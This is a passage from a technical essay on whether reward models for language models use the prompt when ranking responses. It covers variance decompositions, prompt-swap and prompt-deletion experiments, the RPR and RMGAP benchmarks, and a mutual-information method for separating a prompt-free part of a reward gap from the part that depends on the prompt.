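The reversal rate gives a pair whose score difference goes from +0.01 to −0.01 the same weight as one that goes from +5 to −5. In a sampled judge, noise alone will reverse some close pairs. Ties also need a rule, since the two closed judges in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's study scored 27 and 36 percent of the pairs as ties even after ten ratings were averaged.

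### One dimension and local independence

Wright also requires that the data reflect a single dimension and that the residuals be independent. Human ratings often violate both requirements. A marker may reward neat handwriting as well as good arguments, and two essays by the same student show the same habits.

Reward models combine many qualities in one number, and the prompt may affect each of them differently. In human ratings of the HelpSteer2 training data, differences between prompts accounted for 64 percent of the variance in complexity and 2 percent of the variance in helpfulness. The prompt seems to determine how complex a response is, but not how helpful it is. For a score that mixes the two qualities, the share of variance between prompts will fall somewhere in between.

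ArmoRM shows how much this can matter, because the same network scores the same texts on separate qualities and also gives a combined score. On HelpSteer2, the between-prompt share was 0.51 for its helpfulness output and 0.81 for its combined output. Wrong prompts lowered the helpfulness score by 3.6 standard deviations and the combined score by 2.3.

When a reward model has several outputs, the best remedy is to analyze them separately. Huebner, Skar and Huang's *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory* demonstrates a multivariate method on Norwegian schoolchildren's writing. The method estimates separate variance components for each of eight rating scales, such as vocabulary and spelling, and how the effects on different scales vary together. If the model has only one output, the analyst can at least compare subsets of responses, such as pairs that differ mainly in politeness with pairs that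 differ mainly in accuracy.

Local independence fails when responses share something that the measurement model leaves out. Responses to the same prompt do, so the match effect needs its own term. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found a further sign of this on HelpSteer, where a response's score was associated with the human rating of another response to the same prompt, even after they controlled for the first response's own rating. The association was modest, at 0.06 to 0.16 standard deviations of score per standard deviation of rating, compared with 0.39 to 0.59 for the response's own rating. Some of it may be due to rating noise, since each response had only one rater and the other response's rating could help correct that rater's errors.

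Responses by the same language model can also share traits. A language model that writes bulleted lists for everything may lose points on all its responses under a donor prompt that asks for a single sentence. A study with 1,000 pairs of responses by the same two language models then contains less information than 1,000 independent pairs would, and its margins of error will be too narrow.

Comparing two responses by the same language model removes whatever they share, including the stable traits that distinguish that model from others. Those traits may be a large part of what the reward model rewards. A study could report one context-blind share for pairs from the same language model and another for pairs from different ones. The same-model share is more relevant to best-of-n selection, where a single language model produces all the candidates.

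### Fixed and random facets

Whether a facet is treated as fixed or random also determines what counts as error. In Huebner and colleagues' data, two raters scored 419 texts on eight scales. A student's particular strength on one scale is a source of error if the scales are random, but part of what the test measures if they are fixed.

Fixing the donors has a similar effect for reward models. Suppose V(h) and V(k) are both 1, and a study averages each response's scores over four donor prompts. If the donors are a random sample, the context-blind variance is 1. If they are fixed, the context-blind variance also includes the variance of each response's average interaction with those four prompts, so it is 1 + 1/4 = 1.25.

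Reward models are harder to treat as random. Messing treats language models as fixed because researchers usually select them on purpose and don't want to generalize to a population of models. A small sample of reward models also gives an imprecise estimate of the variance between them. Even if the models are an independent sample from a normal distribution, the 95 percent interval for that variance runs from about 0.4 to 6 times the estimate with six models, and from 0.2 to about 1,000 times the estimate with two.

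The available models are also not independent, so a panel of ten related judges provides fewer than ten independent ratings. Four of the six main reward models in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's study build on Llama networks. Anand found that, after adjusting for how judges use the scale, judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family.

Reporting a context-blind share for each reward model is safer than drawing conclusions about reward models as a class. Even a claim about one training recipe requires several training runs. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained the same 1.7-billion-parameter network with the same settings, two versions typically ranked 15 to 19 percent of the response pairs in opposite orders. Changing the prompt would be expected to reverse a similar percentage of pairs if the context-blind share were 80 or 90 percent.

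### Easy crossing, unfamiliar inputs

An automated rater avoids some of the difficulties of human rating. Messing observes that studies of human raters have to consider how many raters and occasions are feasible, while with language models the only consideration is the number of calls. A person asked to mark one essay as an answer to fifty different questions would find it tedious and would soon remember the essay, but a reward model's scores aren't affected by fatigue or by memory of earlier readings.

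A reward model can score any pair of prompt and response, but not every score is meaningful. Human annotators usually compare reasonable attempts to answer the prompt, so randomly mismatched pairs lie outside most training data. A reward model may reverse its preference under a donor prompt because the other response fits that prompt better, or because the input is so unusual that the model's output is close to arbitrary. Either kind of reversal would increase V(k).

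There is some evidence that judges behave differently with mismatched pairs. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski checked how much probability their open judges assigned to the five permitted ratings. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HelpSteer, this total fell below 90 percent for 8 percent of the original pairs and 24 percent of the mismatched ones, so the judge was more likely to produce something other than a rating when the pair was mismatched.

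Small changes in format can have even larger effects. Developers normally add a special marker at the end of the text that a reward model scores. Wrong prompts lowered the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B by an average of 3.16 standard deviations with the marker, but only 0.51 without it. A researcher who forgot the marker would conclude that this reward model makes little use of the prompt, when the small drop was a result of giving the model input unlike what it normally receives.

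Minimal edits and related tasks are more natural donors than random prompts. The experiment on demographic attributes went further and kept only responses that would be the same for either version of the prompt. But the right ranking may also be the same under such similar prompts, in which case a high context-blind share is not a fault in the reward model. To check, researchers could ask people to compare a sample of the same responses under both prompts and calculate a context-blind share for the human preferences.

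## What happens when the prompt is removed, swapped or changed

The most direct way to test whether a reward model uses the prompt is to change the prompt and rescore the same responses. Researchers who have done this report results that seem to conflict. In one experiment, swapping the prompt hardly changed the typical gap between two responses' scores. In another, nearly every response scored highest under its original prompt.

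### Gaps that stay and scores that fall

Mao and colleagues tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a released reward model, on pairs of responses from two of its training datasets. They calculated the gap between the two scores under the original prompt, then under other prompts drawn at random from the same dataset. The new gaps centered near the original ones; for example, if the winning response scored 2 points higher than the loser under the original prompt, it typically scored about 2 points higher under the random prompts too.

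Mao and colleagues present this result as a graph of means and standard deviations, without a summary number. Both the mean and the standard deviation affect the context-blind share. If a gap is 2 points under the original prompt and averages 2 points under random prompts, with a standard deviation of 1 across the random prompts, the formulas for V(h) and V(k) give a context-blind share of 89 percent. If the random-prompt gaps are normally distributed, the preference reverses under about 2 percent of those prompts. With a standard deviation of 2, the share drops to 67 percent and the preference reverses under 16 percent of them.

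The reward model had also learned during training which response won in each of these pairs. Its score gaps may depend more on the prompt for pairs outside its training data.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski examined the scores of single responses instead of score gaps, scoring 1,038 HelpSteer2 responses under their original prompts and under four random donor prompts each. A reward model that ignored the fit between prompt and response would give a response its highest score under the original prompt about 20 percent of the time. The six main reward models did so 88 to 99 percent of the time. A random donor prompt lowered the score by an average of 1.1 standard deviations for Tulu-3-8B-RM and by 3.2 to 3.7 for the other five.

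To check that this result came from the responses, the researchers replaced every response with the same stock reply, which thanked the user and promised to help. The original prompt then won 19 to 21 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

Choosing more similar donors made little difference. For ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, the average fall was 3.65 standard deviations with random donors, 3.24 with the prompts that shared the most vocabulary with the original, and 3.16 with the prompts closest to it in meaning. A collection of 519 prompts may not contain many close matches, though. New prompts written by a language model came closer:

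- Related tasks lowered the scores by 1.1 to 2.6 standard deviations. The original prompt still beat all three related tasks for 94 to 97 percent of the responses.
- Prompts that asked only part of the original question lowered the scores by 0.7 to 1.3 standard deviations, and the original won for 69 to 79 percent of the responses.

The scores therefore fall less when the response still partly answers the new prompt. However, some of the fall under related tasks occurs because two of the reward models give the original prompts a higher offset than the generated ones. For these two models, the stock reply also scored highest under the original prompt 43 and 47 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance.

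These results fit the earlier finding that the match term is 4 to 18 times as large as the response effect. In the same analysis, replacing one wrong prompt with another changed the score about as much as replacing the response did.

### How both results can be true

The earlier grid with four responses shows how these findings can coexist. Its reward model gave responses a1 and a2 scores of 9 and 7 under their own prompt, and 3 and 1 under the other. In Mao and colleagues' test, the gap between a1 and a2 would be 2 points under either prompt. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's test, every response would score highest under its original prompt, by 6 points. The match effect is the same for a1 and a2, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

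A reward model can thus be very good at detecting off-topic text and still rank two on-topic answers without using the prompt.

The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't determine the size of the match effect. Each response in the training data normally appears only under its own prompt, so any bonus for matching raises both scores in a pair equally and cancels out of the loss, like any other prompt offset. But when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained 1.7-billion-parameter networks with this loss, replacing the prompt with a random donor prompt lowered scores by an average of 2.0 standard deviations, and 95 percent of responses scored higher with their original prompt. The networks' ability to detect a mismatch probably comes from the pretrained language model, though training may also have contributed if some losing responses strayed from the prompt.

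Accuracy on ordinary pairs is a weak indicator of the match effect. The same network trained by regression on ratings had a larger average fall than the Bradley–Terry version, at 2.75 standard deviations, but its accuracy on held-out pairs was nearly the same, at 74 percent compared with 75 percent.

### Whether real reward models rank without the prompt

The cancellation removes the contradiction, but it doesn't prove that any real reward model combines a large match effect with prompt-free ranking. Neither study reports both measurements for the same reward model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski provide some relevant evidence, which mostly suggests that real reward models don't combine the two.

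For HelpSteer, the table gives estimated slopes that show how closely score differences between responses to the same prompt follow differences in human ratings. A slope of 0.39 means that a response rated one standard deviation higher tends to score 0.39 standard deviations higher. The table also shows how often the original prompt beat four random donor prompts.

| Reward model | Original prompt wins | Slope, original prompt | Slope, generic instruction | Slope, random donors |
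|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 99% | 0.39 | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 98% | 0.34 | −0.13 | −0.22 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 98% | 0.41 | −0.19 | −0.17 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | 88% | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 99% | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 99% | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

The slopes differ across the three conditions, so these reward models' rankings depend on the prompt. Under random donors, the last three models keep only a third to a half of their slope. For the first three, the slope turns negative, meaning that responses people rated higher tend to get lower scores, possibly because a better response is often more specific to the original request, so it fits an unrelated request even worse than a vague response does.

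A slope could shrink just because all the gaps shrink when the input is strange, but that can't change its sign. So the prompt affects the ranking itself, at least for the first three models.

The pattern was weaker on HelpSteer2, where all the slopes remained positive. Under random donors, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B's slope fell from 0.40 to 0.13, while Tulu-3-8B-RM's fell only from 0.30 to 0.23. Of the six models, Tulu-3-8B-RM comes closest to ranking responses without using the prompt, and it also has the smallest match effect.

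These slopes measure only the part of each gap that follows human ratings, so they are not context-blind shares. A reward model might favor longer responses under every prompt, which would raise V(h), but the slope would not reflect this if the raters didn't care about length.

QRM-Llama3-8B may detect off-topic text but rank on-topic answers without using the prompt. The data are consistent with this explanation but don't confirm it, and they are evidence against applying it to reward models in general.

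### A missing prompt and a wrong prompt

Removing the prompt might seem a milder version of swapping it. In an experiment with math problems, the two had very different effects.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested reward models that estimate the probability that a solution is correct. They deleted the question, replaced it with another from the dataset, or replaced its numbers with random ones. They measured how far the scores of 32 solutions to each question moved in either direction. Deleting the question moved the scores least and changing its numbers moved them most, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

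A solution to the original question is usually wrong once the numbers change, so a good grader should change its score a lot. The large score changes are therefore evidence that the reward models use the prompt, although Xu and colleagues conclude that the models check whether the text is consistent and don't truly understand the problem. When the question is missing, the solution has nothing to contradict, and it often repeats enough of the problem for a reader to check the steps.

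Changes in a single score can also come from the prompt offset, a problem that best-of-n selection avoids. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, a 7-billion-parameter language model solved 83.2 percent of the problems in MATH500 without selection. Using a reward model to choose the best of four solutions raised this to 85.4 percent, or to 85.8 percent when the question was deleted from the reward model's input.

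This comparison is less informative than it looks. MATH500 has 500 problems, so the difference between 85.4 and 85.8 percent is two problems. Even choosing at random would have lowered the score by only eleven problems, or about two percentage points.

A weaker language model leaves more room for selection to help. The next table shows the average accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on four math benchmarks when a reward model picks the best of eight solutions. The outcome model scores the solution as a whole, while the process model scores each step. Xu and colleagues used the process model's score for the last step.

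| What the reward model sees | Outcome model | Process model |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| Question and solution | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Solution only | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| Another question and the solution | 24.0% | 23.2% |

When the question was removed, selection kept 71 percent of its benefit with the outcome model and 77 percent with the process model. Replacing the question with the wrong one eliminated the benefit.

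When Xu and colleagues deleted the question, the outcome model's accuracy fell to 32.2 percent, about as low as when they deleted the first or second half of the solution (32.2 or 32.6 percent). They nevertheless describe the effect of deleting the question as minor.

The result for the wrong question is harder to interpret. No candidate answers that question, so a correct solution to the original problem does not clearly deserve a higher score. A careful grader would score all eight solutions near zero, and tiny differences in score would determine the choice.

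The context-blind share for these reward models would therefore probably be much higher if it were measured with deleted prompts rather than random questions. Deleting the prompt shows how much of the ranking a reward model can reconstruct from the responses alone, which may contain hints about the prompt. Substituting a random question also introduces the effect of a contradiction between question and solution.

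Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed just part of the prompt. In 163 HelpSteer2 conversations with several turns, they kept only the user's last message before the final response. The scores moved by an average of 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations, depending on the model. The earlier turns affect the scores, but these movements include the offset, so they don't show whether rankings changed.

### Tests where the better response changes

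When the prompt is replaced with a randomly chosen one, there is often no correct ranking of the responses. To test whether a reward model uses the prompt correctly, researchers have built items in which changing the prompt changes which response is better.

An early example is the Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) dataset, from *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). Each item has a prompt, two responses and two contexts. In one item, the user wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response emphasizes nutrition and history, and the other the economics of the pizza industry. The first is better if the context asks for nutritional facts and historical data, and the second if it asks about economic impact.

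GPT-4 Turbo generated more than 20,000 such combinations. Each context comes in two forms. The *criterion* is a direct statement of what matters in a response, similar to a rating instruction. The *scenario* describes the user's situation, such as a student preparing for a business competition, and is closer to an ordinary prompt.

Because each preference has a matching reversal, a judge that ignores the context should get about half the items right. Pitis and colleagues confirmed this by leaving the context out. The table gives some of their results.

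| Judge | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM, a 13B reward model | 52% | 88% | 77% |
| Mistral RM, a 7B reward model | 51% | 87% | 75% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90% | 75% |
| People, on 100 items | – | 97% | 95% |

Even these older reward models used the context in most cases. They did worse with scenarios, where a judge first has to work out what the user needs, while people did almost equally well with both.

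The items are fairly easy by design. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the contexts and responses to match each other, and a response about economic benefits shares obvious vocabulary with a request for economic benefits.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, made the differences subtler. They took existing prompts and had language models write four responses to each, all in different styles. The styles had five levels each of formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, and any two styles had to differ by at least eight levels in total. Another language model then read all four responses and, for each one, wrote a new prompt that would make it the best choice.

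One set of responses explains the term "armed robbery". A terse, formal response suits a prompt that asks for a precise legal definition, while a casual, wordy one suits a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers. For math and coding tasks, Zhou and Li checked that the answers were correct, so that only style should determine which response is better.

The benchmark contains 1,097 sets of four responses. As in RPR, a reward model that ignored the prompt would get half of the pairwise comparisons right. Zhou and Li also tested four of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's six main reward models, so one can compare the two tests.

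| Reward model | Original prompt beats four random donors | Right choice between two styles |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 99% | 70.0% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 99% | 67.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 64.7% |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | 88% | 62.7% |
| Expected by chance | 20% | 50% |

(Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used version 0.2 of the third model, which may not be the version that Zhou and Li tested.)

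All four reward models are much better at distinguishing responses that belong to a prompt from those that don't than at picking the better of two relevant responses. Picking the best of all four responses is harder still. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B did so 49 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance.

The two tests may measure the same ability at different levels of detail. The match effect cancels out between two responses that fit the prompt equally well. In RPR and RMGAP, one response fits better, so a reward model that judged fit precisely enough would get every item right.

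### What an accuracy of 70 percent means

Each pair of styles in RMGAP appears under a prompt that suits the first response and under one that suits the second. Let C be the proportion of pairs that a reward model gets right under both prompts, and W the proportion it gets wrong under both. In the remaining pairs, it prefers the same response each time and is right once. Its accuracy is therefore

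1/2 + (C − W)/2

For an accuracy of 70 percent, C − W must be 40 percent. The reward model then correctly reverses its preference for between 40 and 70 percent of the pairs and keeps the same preference for at most 60 percent.

Accuracy also does not reflect score changes that are too small to reverse a preference. In the earlier example, the gap between the two responses is 4 points under one prompt and 1 point under the other, so the same response wins under both. If each prompt suited a different response, the reward model would be right for only one prompt, and its accuracy would be 50 percent. A reward model that ignores the prompt would have the same accuracy, although the context-blind share in the example is only 47 percent.

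Some of the errors may also come from the labels, since two styles might suit a request equally well. Language models wrote the prompts and responses in RMGAP and did most of the checking, while people inspected a random 20 percent of the sets.

### Training on reversed preferences

A network can't fit reversed preferences without using the prompt, so adding them to the training data should encourage it to do so.

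Pitis and colleagues trained Mistral RM further on about 34,000 examples, most from RPR and the rest from a general preference dataset. On new prompts, its accuracy rose from 87 to 98.5 percent with criteria and from 75 to 96 percent with scenarios. On a separate dataset, where the better response depends on a system prompt, its accuracy rose from 68 to 79 percent.

Mao and colleagues had less success with a cruder kind of reversal. They took comparisons from SHP, a dataset of preferences between Reddit comments, and added copies with the winner and loser swapped. To justify the swap, they ended each copy's prompt by asking for a response as long or as short as possible, whichever favored the original loser.

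A 1-billion-parameter reward model trained in the ordinary way on this mixture scored 46.4 percent on RewardBench, a benchmark of pairwise accuracy, while one trained on the original comparisons alone scored 52.0 percent. Mao and colleagues think the reversed examples were easier to learn, because only length mattered in them, and that the network applied the preferences it learned from them to the other examples. Reversed examples favor networks that use the prompt, but ordinary training on them can still fail.

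### How much prompt dependence is right

A reward model must change its rankings with the prompt to score high on RPR or RMGAP, but many good judgments don't depend on the prompt. Pitis and colleagues borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgment "basic" if it is supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances and "non-basic" otherwise. They suggest that many, perhaps most, comparisons of responses are non-basic. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor.

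Truthfulness is closer to a basic value. A true statement deserves more credit than a false one under almost any request for information, so a reward model is usually right to favor truth whatever the prompt. Exceptions include requests for an example of a common misconception or a lie for a character in a novel.

Correct arithmetic is similar, because a calculation error makes a solution worse whatever the question was. Xu and colleagues' reward models should therefore be able to keep part of their benefit when the question is missing. It is not a fault that this part of their judgment ignores the prompt.

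The right amount of prompt dependence also varies between datasets. On Preference Bench, another dataset with explicit criteria, UltraRM's accuracy was 89 percent without the criteria and 91 percent with them. The better response in that dataset is usually better under most criteria, so a ranking that largely ignores the context is appropriate. On RPR, the same reward model's accuracy exceeded 52 percent only with the criteria.

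Here, a change in ranking when the prompt changes is *warranted* if well-informed people would make the same change. A reward model can err by failing to make a warranted change or by making an unwarranted one.

Pitis and colleagues provoked the first mistake with strange instructions. They took comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, and added a statement that the user wanted bad examples and that poor responses should get higher ratings. UltraRM still agreed with the original human preference 72 percent of the time, down from 77 percent. A judge that followed the instruction would have agreed well under 50 percent of the time, as GPT-4 Turbo did, at 39 percent. Ordinary reward models probably see few such requests in training, so this is an extreme test.

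Paraphrases test for the second mistake. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's study, a paraphrase moved scores by 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations on average, far less than a wrong prompt did. Differences between paraphrases made up 1 to 5 percent of total variance. Even if all of this variance affected the rankings, the context-blind share for paraphrases would be roughly 90 percent or more for each of the six reward models.

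Zhou and Li used a stricter test. They wrote two paraphrases of each prompt and counted how often a reward model ranked all four responses identically under the original and both paraphrases. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B did so 58 percent of the time. A ranking of four responses involves six pairs, and all six must keep their order for the rankings to match. If the pairs changed independently, a 58 percent match rate would require 91 percent of them to keep their order across all three wordings.

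Zhou and Li asked the language model Qwen3-235B to rank all four responses at once. It chose the right style about as often as the Skywork model, in 69.8 percent of pairs, but gave the same order under all three wordings only 16 percent of the time. Some of the changes in order may be random variation between runs, which would occur even with identical prompts. Either way, Qwen's rankings changed far more often than the Skywork model's without matching the users' requests any better, so a larger context-sensitive variance would not make it the better judge.

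## Extracting the prompt-free reward by mutual information

The context-blind share is calculated from averages over prompts, which a few extreme scores can dominate. Mao and colleagues reject averaging partly for this reason. They define the prompt-free part of a reward by which response the reward model would prefer, and how strongly, if the prompt were unknown.

### The outlier objection

Their counterexample has two responses, y1 and y2. Under 0.1 percent of prompts, y1 scores 1,000,000 and y2 scores 0. Under the rest, y1 scores 0 and y2 scores 1. The average score is 1,000 for y1 and 0.999 for y2, so y1 looks far better, although y2 scores higher under 99.9 percent of prompts.

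Variance components have the same weakness. V(h) depends on the square of the mean gap between two responses, and V(k) on how much the gap varies between prompts. Here the gap has a mean of about 999 and a standard deviation of about 31,600, so the context-blind share is

999² / (999² + 31,600²) ≈ 0.1 percent

Two randomly chosen prompts give opposite rankings only 0.2 percent of the time, even though this share makes the ranking look almost entirely dependent on the prompt. The reversal rate would reveal the discrepancy. Because both variances are averages over pairs, one such pair could also outweigh thousands of ordinary ones in a real study.

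Mao and colleagues also argue against averaging because training doesn't determine the prompt offset, so scores under different prompts can have different scales and shouldn't be combined. This is a good reason not to compare averages over different sets of prompts. But if both responses are scored under the same prompts, the offsets cancel in the mean gap, and only the problem of outliers remains.

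Outliers shouldn't count in best-of-n selection, where only the highest-scoring response to each prompt matters. But in reinforcement learning, a response that earns a million points on one prompt in a thousand would dominate the expected reward.

### Choosing a split with mutual information

As before, let D(x) be the score of y1 minus the score of y2 under prompt x. Mao and colleagues write this gap as a sum:

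D(x) = d + e(x)

The *prompt-free gap* d is the same under every prompt, and the *prompt-related gap* e(x) is the rest of the reward gap under prompt x. Any value of d satisfies these definitions, so choosing one requires a rule.

Their rule uses *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one random variable reduces uncertainty about another:

MI(A; B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B)

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. Two independent flips, A and B, have a joint entropy of 2 bits, so their mutual information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If B is a copy of A, the joint entropy is 1 bit and the mutual information is 1 bit.

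To apply this to a reward model, they use the Bradley–Terry rule to turn gaps into random choices between the two responses:

| Choice | Probability of choosing y1 |
|---|---|
| Full | σ(D(x)) |
| Averaged | The average of σ(D(x)) over prompts |
| Prompt-free | σ(d) |
| Prompt-related | σ(e(x)) |

The prompt-related choice must have no mutual information with the averaged choice. The prompt-free choice must have the same mutual information with the averaged choice as with the full choice, which is meant to keep prompt-specific information out of the prompt-free choice. These conditions also hold for an absurd split in which e is always plus infinity and d is always minus infinity, because neither choice then varies, so neither carries any information. To rule this out, the method also maximizes the entropy of the prompt-related choice.

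Mao and colleagues prove that the condition on the prompt-free choice holds whenever the prompt-free reward depends only on the response. They also prove that the following solution is optimal:

E_x[σ(D(x) − d)] = 1/2

E_x is the average over prompts. Once d is subtracted, the reward model on average prefers neither response. The left side falls as d rises, so each pair has exactly one solution. The solution is positive when y1's average chance of winning is above 50 percent and negative when it is below. In the counterexample above, d is about −1, which favors y2.

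The proof shows that this solution reaches the maximum entropy, but other solutions can too, because the conditions apply to the dataset as a whole. Suppose the averaged choice is y1 with 70 percent probability in each of two pairs. The prompt-related choice could be y1 with 40 percent probability in one pair and 60 percent in the other, and it would still be even overall and give no information about the averaged choice. Requiring an even choice within every pair is sensible, but this doesn't follow from mutual information alone.

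### Two examples with three prompts

Suppose three prompts are equally likely and have gaps of 3, 1 and −1. Setting d to 1 leaves prompt-related gaps of 2, 0 and −2, which correspond to probabilities of 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12. These probabilities average 0.5, so d is 1, the same as the mean gap.

Now suppose the gaps are 10, 0 and 0. The mean is 3.33, but d is about 1.10. Subtracting 1.10 leaves 8.90, −1.10 and −1.10, with probabilities of 1.00, 0.25 and 0.25, which again average 0.5. Raising the largest gap from 10 to 1,000 would raise the mean to 333 but leave d at about 1.10, because the probability for that prompt is already almost 1.

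A computer can find d by binary search. Starting with a range from −16 to 16, it tries the midpoint, 0. The average probability is 0.67, which is too high, so d is above 0. The next midpoint, 8, gives 0.29, so d is below 8. Trying 4, 2 and 1 narrows the range to between 1 and 2, and each further step halves it. The gaps don't change during the search, so the reward model has to score each response only once per prompt.

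Since σ(u) − 1/2 = tanh(u/2)/2, the equation for d has the same form as the one for the *log-cosh* estimator, which Saleh and Saleh (2022) analyze in *Statistical Properties of the log-cosh Loss Function Used in Machine Learning*. That estimator behaves like a mean when the numbers are close together and more like a median when they are far apart. In one of their examples, 24 numbers lie between −2.80 and 3.07 and a 25th is 20.50. The mean is 0.73, the median is −0.23 and the log-cosh estimate is −0.06.

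The scale of the scores therefore matters. If the gaps are 1, 0 and 0, d is 0.33, the same as the mean to two decimal places. Multiplying every score by 10 raises the mean tenfold, but raises d only to 1.10. This smaller increase makes sense if the scores are log-odds of people's preferences, since a gap of 10 means near certainty. It is harder to justify if the scale is arbitrary.

Robustness also has a drawback, because prompt-free gaps don't always add up across pairs. Suppose y1 beats y2 by 10, 0 and 0 points under the three prompts, and y2 beats y3 by 0, 10 and 0. Both prompt-free gaps are 1.10. But y1 beats y3 by 10, 10 and 0, which gives a prompt-free gap of 8.90 instead of 2.20. No set of prompt-free scores for the three responses can produce all three gaps. The mean gaps do add up (3.33 + 3.33 ≈ 6.67), so a context-blind score b(y) for each response can produce them. The inconsistency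 doesn't arise in most preference datasets, where each response appears in only one pair, but it means d can't simply replace the mean in an analysis of variance.

### Which prompts count

For the average over x in the equation for d, Mao and colleagues weight each prompt by the probability that it was the source of the two responses. By Bayes' rule, this probability is proportional to how common the prompt is, multiplied by the probability of generating both responses from it. A developer who has the language model that wrote the responses can use it to compute the generation probabilities. The method uses importance sampling, which means it draws prompts from the dataset and weights them accordingly.

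With exact probabilities, the original prompt would usually get almost all the weight. If two short responses contain 100 words in total, and each word is on average twice as likely under the original prompt as under another, the original gets about 10^30 times as much weight as the other. Then d almost equals the original gap, so nearly the whole preference counts as prompt-free, even if the reward model uses the prompt perfectly.

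For datasets where the generation probabilities are unknown, the original prompt gets a fixed weight p, and the other sampled prompts share the rest equally. The choice of p can change the result completely. Suppose the gap is 4 under the original prompt and 0 under all the others:

| Weight of the original prompt | Prompt-free gap |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 2.00 |
| 90% | 3.79 |

Mao and colleagues acknowledge that when p = 1 the method treats the whole preference as prompt-free. They call this a pessimistic estimate because no other prompt in the data supports the preference. The estimate's caution may be useful in training, but the estimate fails as a measurement because a reward model that ignores the prompt would get the same result as one that relies on it. A better way to measure prompt neglect would be to choose a set of donor prompts, weight them equally and report d for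 that set.

### Training on pairs with a small prompt-free gap

Mao and colleagues choose which pairs to train on by calculating d, the winner's advantage over the loser, for each pair. A large positive d means that the reward model would score the winner higher even without the prompt, so training on that pair could reinforce a preference that ignores the prompt. A negative d means that the model would score the loser higher without the prompt, so the prompt's effect has to outweigh that preference for the model to rank the pair correctly.

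At each step, the algorithm trains only on pairs whose d is below a threshold. It finds the threshold by dividing recent values of d into a low and a high cluster, and updates it gradually. It returns pairs above the threshold to the dataset a limited number of times, since their d may fall later.

To test the method, Mao and colleagues selected comparisons from SHP so that the longer response won in 80 percent of pairs. They trained 1-billion-parameter reward models with and without prioritization, three times each. The average score on RewardBench was 50.6 percent with plain training and 55.8 percent with prioritization, with standard deviations of about 1 point. Scores rose by almost 9 points on safety comparisons but only about 1 point on the hard chat comparisons.

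This experiment also provides some evidence that d can detect a preference the researchers built into the data. During plain training, d rose quickly for pairs won by the longer response and fell for pairs won by the shorter one. The mean gap might have detected this preference too, but the researchers don't show that comparison.

Mao and colleagues also applied prioritization to their mixture of ordinary comparisons and reversed ones with length requests. This raised the RewardBench average from 46.4 to 51.6 percent, almost the score from training without the reversed examples. But they explain that the method favored the original examples over the reversed ones. It may have recovered the lost accuracy mainly by training less on the examples where the prompt mattered most. RewardBench doesn't measure whether the reward model learned to follow the length requests.

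For a more realistic test, they used 300,000 comparisons from a large public collection. They included the method from *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), which creates extra training examples using responses from other prompts. The table gives RewardBench accuracy averaged over three runs.

| Training method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| RRM | 0.77 | 0.70 |
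| Prioritized | 0.82 | 0.75 |

Prioritization also improved the selection of responses. In another experiment, reward models trained on SHP each selected the best of 32 responses from a language model. On AlpacaEval 2, the selected responses had a length-controlled win rate of 35.8 percent with the plain reward model, 41.1 percent with RRM and 44.7 percent with prioritization.

### When the parts multiply

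Mao and colleagues name the additive form as the main limitation of their method. This form may not suit every reward model or dataset, so the two parts may not match their true values. The method therefore doesn't use the prompt-related part directly as a score.

Any gap can be written as d + e(x), so the problem is how to interpret the two terms. Suppose a score is the length of a response, in multiples of the average, times a factor for how well it fits the prompt. Two responses have lengths 2 and 1. Under a prompt that suits the longer response, the fit factors are 1 and 0.1, so the scores are 2 and 0.1 and the gap is 1.9. If both had length 1, the gap would be 0.9, so the extra length adds 1 point. Under a prompt that suits the shorter response, the fit factors swap and the gap is −0.8. If both had length 1, it would be −0.9, so the extra length adds only 0.1 points. The preference for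 length is prompt-free in an obvious sense, but no single value of d represents its contribution.

In a simulation with a reward of this kind, d still tended to be lower for pairs whose winner was shorter, so prioritizing pairs with low d would still counteract the length bias. This supports using d to sort training pairs, which requires less accuracy than measurement, even when the size of d is wrong.

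### Other ways to reduce the prompt-free part

RRM changes the training data without estimating d. For each prompt, Liu, Xiong and colleagues add the responses from two other examples, making six responses and fourteen new pairs. They label a response written for the prompt as better than any borrowed one, and two borrowed responses as tied. With these additions, a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.61 to 84.15 percent, but its accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.58 to 90.62 percent.

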